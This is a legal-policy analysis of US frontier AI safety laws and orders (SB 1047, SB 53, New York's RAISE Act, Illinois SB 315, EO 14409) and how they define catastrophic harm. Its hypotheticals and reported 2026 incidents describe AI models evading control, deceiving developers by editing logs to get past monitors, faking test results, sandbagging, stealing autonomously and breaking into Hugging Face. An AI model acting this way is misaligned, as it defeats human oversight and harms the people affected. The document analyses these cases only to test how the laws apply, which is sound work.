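Critical harm was harder to test for than hazardous capability. An evaluator can give volunteers a laboratory task and measure how much further they get with the model's help. But that doesn't measure how likely the model is to contribute to mass deaths, which also depends on how many people want to cause them and how well others are defended. In June the committee proposed to forbid release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final text replaced "can" with "will", which made the risk even harder to assess in a laboratory.

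### The burden of proof

The February draft treated a large model as dangerous until its developer could rule the danger out. Before training, the developer had to consider whether it could make a positive safety determination, which meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A model also qualified if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and follow official guidance.

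The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because developers would have to test a model to show that it was safe but could not train the model until they had shown this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied that the Chamber had misread the bill. Developers had to determine only whether they could make the finding, and those that could not were free to train under safeguards. The committee expected most developers to be in that position. Its reading fits the text better, although a separate provision of the draft did forbid training where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Still, the Chamber had a point that a model is hard to judge before it exists.

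By April 16, in the renamed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the finding had become a "limited duty exemption". The earlier provision that developers "shall" consider it became one that they "may" seek it. The new name was more accurate because it described a legal benefit without suggesting that anyone had certified the model as safe. In the June 5 version, the California Legislature eased the standard to "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, and added a definition under which this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

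Two weeks later the privacy committee abolished the exemption. It quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument with approval, although its Senate colleagues had rejected that argument in April. It also gave a better reason, which was that if the bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them on their developers' word. Developers of covered models could no longer avoid the safety work by predicting a good result. Even a company with a large but obviously weak model would have to write a protocol and pay auditors. But the committee also removed the ban on training where unreasonable risk remained. The final bill restricted what a developer did with a finished model.

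The committee also changed "refrain from" to "shall not" in the bill's rule against releasing dangerous models. It had found in the Merriam-Webster dictionary that "refrain" suggests resisting a passing impulse, and worried that a developer might argue it only had to try its best.

"Reasonable assurance" remained in the rules for safety protocols until August, when Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in negligence law and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. California's Civil Code already imposed a general duty of this kind.

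Assurance concerns a result, while care concerns conduct. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend, finds nothing alarming, and still does not understand why its model behaves as it does. It might be unable to give reasonable assurance that the model is safe, but it could well have taken reasonable care. In a lawsuit, the attorney general would normally have to prove that it had not. The final text listed four considerations for the court:

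- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk.

The comparison with other developers could have helped a careless company if the whole industry was careless. However, the considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a judge could still have found that common practice was not good enough. The attorney general would also have had some evidence to start with, because developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, publish their protocols with some redactions, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

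### What counted as a critical harm

In the version the California Legislature passed in August, a covered model, or a copy derived from one, had to cause or "materially enable" one of these harms:

- **weapons**: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone makes or uses;
- **cyberattack**: mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them;
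- **autonomous crime**: mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of certain kinds if a human did it;
- **other grave harms** to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether twenty deaths were enough. The weapons clause also set no dollar threshold for damage. If someone had used a model to build a radioactive device that killed nobody but left a city centre uninhabitable, the clause would not have applied, and a prosecutor would have had to rely on the catch-all at the end of the list. The catch-all covered unforeseen dangers but left developers unsure what else to test for. Its requirement of comparable severity set some limit.

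The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, supported the bill but objected to its $500 million damage threshold. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, it called the figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early tests. A tester can see whether a model breaks into a simulated water plant, but not what the same attack would cost a real city. The institute wanted to drop the figure and also count property damage from weapons. Legislators kept the figure, but the June amendments added mass casualties as an alternative to it. Under the February draft, a cyberattack that killed hundreds of hospital patients would have counted only if it also caused $500 million in damage or fell under the catch-all.

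The February exclusion, based on what people could do "without access to a covered model", had an absurd consequence. The privacy committee gave the example of an autonomous robot on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's maker could just as easily have stabbed people with a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said the comparison was meant for information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee limited the exclusion to information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

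The committee conceded that this wording also had problems. It could exclude information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it. It also gave AI companies some of the protection that websites have for what their users post. The August text narrowed the exclusion to information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a plan for a biological weapon. The harm would count even if each paper were public, because an ordinary person could not combine them into such a plan.

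The final text also excluded harms that the developer's work on the model did not cause or materially enable. If a covered model was only one part of a larger program, the harm counted only if the model contributed materially to the program's ability to do it. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one from scratch just as easily, in which case the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm. This restored much of the February comparison in a form familiar from ordinary liability law, though the bill did not explain how much help is "material".

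### Borrowing from the Penal Code

The clause on autonomous crime was the most original part of the bill. Wiener's drafters compared a machine's conduct with a human's so that no one would have to prove the machine's motives.

In February the clause covered model conduct that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. Taking someone else's coat, for example, is theft only if the taker means to keep it, and nobody knows how to show that a neural network had such an intention. The June 5 version therefore specified a human "with the necessary mental state". That wording assigned the intention to a hypothetical human, so a court needed evidence only of what the model had done. Later in June the privacy committee proposed limiting the clause to serious or violent felonies.

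The final text instead required the conduct to result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. The conduct also had to be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime in the Penal Code "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or would be soliciting or aiding such a crime. Suppose an AI agent, told to raise money for its owner, breaks into thousands of bank accounts and moves $600 million. A person who did that deliberately would be committing theft, so the harm counts regardless of what happened inside the agent.

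The drafters made the bill somewhat less clear by dropping the phrase about the human's mental state. A developer could have argued that a person who moved the money by honest mistake would have committed no crime. The Legislature presumably still wanted courts to imagine a human with a guilty state of mind, since courts would otherwise again have to ask what the agent intended, but the final text did not make this clear.

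Because the clause included gross negligence, it could cover harm done openly as well as harm done by treacherous machines. One example is the agent from the discussion of Biden's order that openly deletes a hospital's records, provided that the deletion caused mass casualties or enough damage. But the clause had gaps. It might not cover a market crash caused by several agents whose individual trades were lawful. It also left out crimes outside California's Penal Code, such as securities fraud, which is in the Corporations Code. And the model had to act with "limited" human oversight, so a developer could argue that the clause did not apply if its staff had been watching, even if they had failed to stop anything.

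The bill's incident-reporting rules came closest to addressing loss of control. They required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own "other than at the request of a user", if its weights escaped, or if controls on modifying it failed. An event counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so a company could argue that a strange episode was harmless. The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models.

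### Which models, and whose copies

In February the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. It also covered models that could be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, which was meant to include newer models that needed less computing. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and the bill's author promised more clarity. The June 5 version removed the performance criterion and added one for cost, so a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing at market prices.

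The cost condition reassured small companies, but it also let the effective computing threshold rise as prices fell. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million and prices then halved, the same run would cost $50 million and no longer be covered. Only runs above 2 × 10^26 operations would be covered. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the Legislature could have lowered the cost threshold, as the privacy committee pointed out.

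Early drafts of SB 1047 exempted "derivative models" from most duties and defined them to include unmodified copies. A company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copies were exempt. The privacy committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for "covered model derivatives" as well.

SB 1047 also had to settle how far a developer should answer for what others do to its model. The committee's version made the original developer responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted whether any developer could guarantee safety across that much fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour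 after 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated that those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data.

In August Wiener added a permanent minimum of $10 million in fine-tuning costs, below which a person would have no duties as a developer. The amendment protected academics and start-ups, but it seems to have introduced a drafting error. The final definition of a derivative includes a copy fine-tuned with *up to* 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out cheaply fine-tuned copies, which are the most common kind. The drafters probably repeated the phrase from the definition of a covered model, where it makes sense. The original developer might still have been liable for releasing the model that made the cheap copy possible.

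### Critics, and what Anthropic asked for

The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill equated size with risk, and so burdened large, responsible models while ignoring small, malicious ones. Its stronger complaint was that the bill's duties were vague. Early drafts required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices, though the field had hardly any. Wiener had deliberately left the term open because standards were still developing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague". The final bill required developers only to "consider" best practices and guidance. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman of Meta similarly argued that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist" and endangered open-source models.

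Developers of open models feared above all that they would have to build in a switch to turn off copies on other people's computers. The June amendments addressed this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls, but developers still risked liability for models they could no longer recall.

The trade group Chamber of Progress dismissed the harms themselves as "speculative fiction". In response, the Senate Judiciary Committee cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also cited support for the bill from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This evidence showed that informed people took the danger seriously, but it left open whether a company could apply the definitions.

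Anthropic's objections had the most visible effect on the text. In July 2024 it told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it so that the state would punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, and would treat the quality of a company's safety protocol as evidence of whether it had taken reasonable care. It also asked them to scrap the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule on uniform pricing. The August amendments made many of these changes. Calvin credits talks with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" without naming a company, but Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals.

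Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek civil penalties from a developer for breaking the safety rules only if the violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A first penalty could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing used for training. That was $10 million for a model at the $100 million minimum, compared with at least $500 million for a critical harm, though courts could also award damages. Anthropic had wanted the bill to go further, with almost no enforcement until harm had occurred. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he was not certain.

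### The veto

*Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported that the Assembly approved the bill on August 28, after national figures had criticised and praised it. The Senate agreed to the final text the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), his concerns were about which models the bill covered.

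In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted it for ignoring whether people used a model in high-risk settings or for important decisions. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not object to the list of critical harms.

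Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger. But SB 1047 used its threshold only to decide who had to look for danger, and lowering it would have brought in the small companies that opponents said they were protecting. His point about the settings where models are used is weaker for this kind of harm. A hospital's use of a model to choose treatments is a reason for rules about hospitals, but a model that can help a stranger make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever its developer meant people to use it. The next year, in SB 53, Wiener kept a threshold based on computing power and replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk".

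## "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois law

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the term "catastrophic risk." It doesn't mention "critical harm," the term used in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. New York's legislators passed a bill in June 2025 that used "critical harm," then switched to California's term in 2026. Illinois enacted a law with California's term in July 2026.

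SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as an event, so its drafters needed to specify separately how likely that event had to be. SB 53 includes the likelihood in its definition of "catastrophic risk".

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

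- **weapons**: gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- **autonomous attacks and crimes**: acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- **evasion**: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

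The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. If a company estimates that a model has one chance in a thousand of helping someone kill 60 people next year, the company has to decide for itself whether that risk is material, and a judge might later disagree.

SB 53's casualty figure is clearer than SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties", and its damage threshold, unlike SB 1047's, also applies to weapons. But the threshold is twice as high, so if an agent stole $600 million, the loss would be enough for a critical harm under SB 1047 but well below the threshold in SB 53. Property includes intangible property, which presumably covers cryptocurrency, but a fall in share prices doesn't count.

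The drafters narrowed other parts of the definition. A cyberattack now counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a gang that directs a model's hacking step by step would not qualify. The drafters also cut the list of crimes to the four named ones, which leaves out arson, for example.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so the army's lawful use of a model can't be a catastrophic risk, even if it kills many people. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

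### "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" in its findings and its list of reportable incidents but doesn't define it. The evasion clause comes closest to explaining it, and is closer to what safety researchers mean by the phrase than anything in earlier American statutes.

The clause on evading control doesn't require a weapon, a crime or proof of the model's intent. If a model escaped its developer's servers and blacked out a region by mistake, the event would qualify if the damage was large enough. Unlike the clause in Biden's executive order, this one doesn't require deception, so a model that openly ignored an instruction to stop could count as evading control.

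The meaning of "control" is less clear. California's drafters described something the model does, whereas the EU code of practice describes what people can no longer do. "Evading" suggests that someone is trying to keep control of the model. An agent that keeps deleting a hospital's records after its operators press the stop button seems to fit. If it finishes before anyone notices, a lawyer could argue that it did not evade control. A gradual handover of decisions to AI probably doesn't fit at all.

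The words "developer or user" are also hard to apply when the developer and the user want different things. If a criminal tricks a model into dropping its safeguards, he controls it and the developer does not, but it is unclear whether the model or the criminal evaded the developer's control. The same question arises when a thief runs a stolen copy. Read literally, the words also cover a model that refuses its user's order to attack a dam, because it is escaping that user's control. This causes no problem in practice, since a refusal is unlikely to hurt 50 people.

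The clause applies before a model reaches the public, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Large developers must explain how they handle risks from their own internal use of models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This avoids the EU dispute over whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing.

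A similar phrase appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the state's RAISE Act. It would have required developers to test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". California's bill dates from January 2025 and New York's from March, but both changed during the year, so the similar wording doesn't show which state borrowed from the other.

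### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

| Incident | Harm that must already have happened |
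|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | "Harm", with no minimum stated |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

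One injured person is enough to make a loss of control reportable, far fewer than the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. But if the model destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody, the rule on loss of control would not apply. The company would then have to decide whether a catastrophic risk had "materialised" even though the damage stayed below $1 billion, which the law leaves unclear.

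The rule on stolen weights is the weakest of the four. If spies copy a model that can guide a novice through making a virus, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt, and by then the spies may have had the weights for months. Neither SB 1047 nor the EU code made the duty to report such a theft depend on an injury.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, in which a theft of weights also counts if it leads only to property damage. The chapter uses this definition to decide which employees it protects, who are those whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, but the definition doesn't widen the duty to report.

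### Deceiving the developer

Deception is the only ground on which a company must report before any harm has occurred. It is the statute's closest equivalent to scheming, although an engineer doesn't need to show that the model has its own goals. If an agent edits its activity log and a monitor therefore misses a forbidden download, the log is evidence, but the engineer must still show that the agent edited it to subvert the monitoring rather than, say, to save space. The agent's written reasoning may help show this if it is accurate.

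The model must use the deception "against the frontier developer". Deceiving a customer is not enough, and deceiving an outside evaluator may not be enough unless it also undermines the developer's own monitoring.

The definition leaves out deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Testers often give a model a reason and an opportunity to deceive them, and a company that had to report every resulting deception might run fewer such tests. The exception is fairly narrow. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of its virology knowledge, the exception shouldn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. But a company could widen the exception by describing its evaluations broadly.

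The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" excludes more cases. A coding agent that fakes a test result to finish a job has deceived its developer, but a company could plausibly conclude that the deception has little bearing on the risk of mass deaths, even though a safety researcher might see it as an early sign of something worse. The company first decides whether an incident meets the requirement, and if it decides that the incident does not, the state may never learn of it.

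### Publishing the plan

SB 53 does not include SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. One of SB 53's findings mentions developers "taking due care", but findings do not create legal duties.

California's law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans. A frontier developer is one that trains a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million the year before. Large developers must write a "frontier AI framework", post it on their websites and follow it. The framework describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the Office of Emergency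 Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

In September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Suppose a company finds that its model could help a novice make a virus. The company may release the model if its framework permits release with extra monitoring, but it breaks the law if it releases the model when the framework forbids it. It could rewrite the framework first, but would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

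A company therefore takes less legal risk if it promises less. Publishing the frameworks is supposed to counteract this, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section doesn't mention them, so they face no fine under it if they don't comply.

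In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) describes a law that legislators weakened after lobbying by technology companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is fair, because the law doesn't require anyone outside a company to check the company's account.

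### The expert report and the sponsors

The preference for disclosure came largely from a report that Newsom commissioned. After vetoing SB 1047, he convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53's findings credit the group with "sound principles". When Wiener expanded the bill on July 9, his office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new provisions built on the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

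That month the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added more of the group's recommendations. Its amendments required developers to disclose their capability thresholds and say whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. To spare start-ups, the committee also limited the main duties to companies with more than $100 million in revenue. The enacted law keeps the capability thresholds, raises the revenue threshold to $500 million, and drops the shutdown disclosure.

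*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues for this method on the grounds that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, the public may suffer. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, had co-led Newsom's group, so this is partly a defence of his own advice. The argument also depends on companies disclosing what matters, which the narrow definition of an incident makes less likely.

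AI safety advocates had a formal role as well. The California Legislature's analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, when Encode was called Encode Justice. Their sponsorship shows that advocates promoted the bill, but not that they wrote the clauses on evasion and deception.

### What New York and Illinois copied

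According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom's signing statement called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill that drew heavily on SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to replace the bill with California's entire text or veto it. She and its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of it. She signed the rewritten act on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

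| | New York, first version | California SB 53 | New York, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "critical harm" | "catastrophic risk" | "catastrophic risk" | "catastrophic risk" |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| "Single incident" required | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evasion of control | Something to test for | Part of the definition | Part of the definition | Part of the definition |
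| Reportable before any harm | Autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of weights, failed controls, unauthorised use | Deception of the developer | Deception of the developer | Deception of the developer |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |

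The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The rewrite made the casualty threshold easier to meet and moved evasion of control from a list of things to test for into the definition of catastrophic risk.

Most of the other changes narrowed the act. The first version would have required a company to report a model that acted without a user's request, or weights that escaped, whenever the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output (distillation) if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such rule, so a distilled model is covered only if it passes 10^26 operations itself.

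New York's law still differs slightly from California's. A Californian framework describes how a company "approaches" its risks, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. "Handles" is a better word for a regulator, because a company can have an approach to a problem without doing anything about it. New York's drafters also shortened California's finding about possible catastrophic risks by removing its examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. "Loss of control" appears in New York's law only as a kind of incident.

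New York also created an office, funded by the companies, in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasises that this office can issue rules. The office might therefore clarify some terms that the three legislatures left vague, such as "control" and "material".

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act repeats both of California's central definitions with only trivial changes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

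The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and gets access to unredacted documents. This partly answers the complaint that nobody has to check what companies report. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, and a company could fully follow a weak framework. Companies must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable form to make them easier for outsiders to compare. Under the text the Illinois Senate passed, skipping the audit can lead to the same penalties as failing to report an incident.

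### One incident or many

The words "single incident" can exclude harm that builds up over many events, and New York's first version did not include them. If criminals used one model's unsupervised agents to steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 small firms over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but a lawyer for the developer could argue that these were 20,000 separate incidents, each too small to qualify. Similarly, if an escaped model caused a few deaths a month by interfering with medical equipment, the total could pass 50 without any single event coming close to that number.

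The statute doesn't define "incident", so a court could group events by their cause. If a model copied itself across the internet and damaged 150 companies in one weekend, most people would call that a single incident. SB 53 supports this reading by directing courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. The year of small thefts would be harder to treat as one incident, especially if different criminals committed them.

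Without the limit, a company might have to count every injury to which a popular model had contributed anywhere, and the total for a product with a billion users could pass 50 through ordinary misfortune. But the list of three behaviours already excludes most ordinary misfortune. Instead of this limit, New York's first version used a similar list and a rule about the developer's share of responsibility. A time limit, such as harm within one year from the same model behaviour, would have covered the thefts and still given companies something they could count. The EU's definition of systemic risk addresses scattered harm more directly because it covers harm that can spread at scale, though it sets no numerical thresholds.

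### The first year

SB 53's main duties took effect in January 2026. The state's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts confidential incident reports from developers and the public. The first official summary of incidents, which will be anonymised, is due on January 1, 2027.

The best-known allegation of a violation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI released it without those safeguards. The attorney general may read the framework differently. The whole dispute is about what OpenAI promised, because SB 53 does not require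 these safeguards from a company that never promised them.

The incident rules faced a more serious test in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the three state laws would require a report. OpenAI had disclosed the event anyway. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

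Later in August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, contrasted the order with Newsom's veto two years earlier.

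The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and widen incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If adopted, the proposals would move California some way back from disclosure towards prevention.

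From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The law doesn't require a review of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", although the events of 2026 raised more doubts about those two terms than about who counts as a large developer.

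## A "covered frontier model" defined by classified tests

California, New York and Illinois put their thresholds in the statute, where any company can read them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, creates a category called "covered frontier model" but does not define it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Security officials were to set the threshold within 60 days, using classified tests of how well a model can hack.

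The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities, which helps explain why the order is almost entirely about cybersecurity.

### How a model becomes covered

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required three bodies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The three bodies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The order doesn't specify whether testers should examine a model alone or connect it to hacking tools, a choice that could change the result a great deal.

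The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. Defense One (2026) describes the director as deciding which systems qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the director's role as including both.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can:

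- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, although many news reports say they come before public release. The aim is to give defenders a head start. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A designation marks a model as both dangerous and something defenders should have early. "Dual-use" would have been a fair name for this category, perhaps fairer than it was for Biden's.

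The section ends by saying that it must not be read to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, a legal-affairs site, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute, and the order invokes none. The rule applies only to "this section", so it doesn't stop officials from using other powers against a model.

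The order does not give anyone a right to sue. A company that disputes a designation can decline to take part, but the order gives it no way to appeal. Under the EU AI Act, a provider can ask for a reassessment of its model and go to court.

### The draft withdrawn in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had led a last-minute push against the draft with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary reviews.

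Section 3 barely changed from the draft, which Gizmodo reproduces in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The only substantial difference is that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. The draft already included the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role and the undefined category.

The leaked draft already contained the bar on licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks and a White House economic official pushed for that language. If so, they must have succeeded before the draft leaked. The shorter review window is a real concession to companies, but the Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to identify the risks.

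### Acting before there was a threshold

The administration began restricting models without waiting for its own test. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". The department was apparently responding to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold to apply. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

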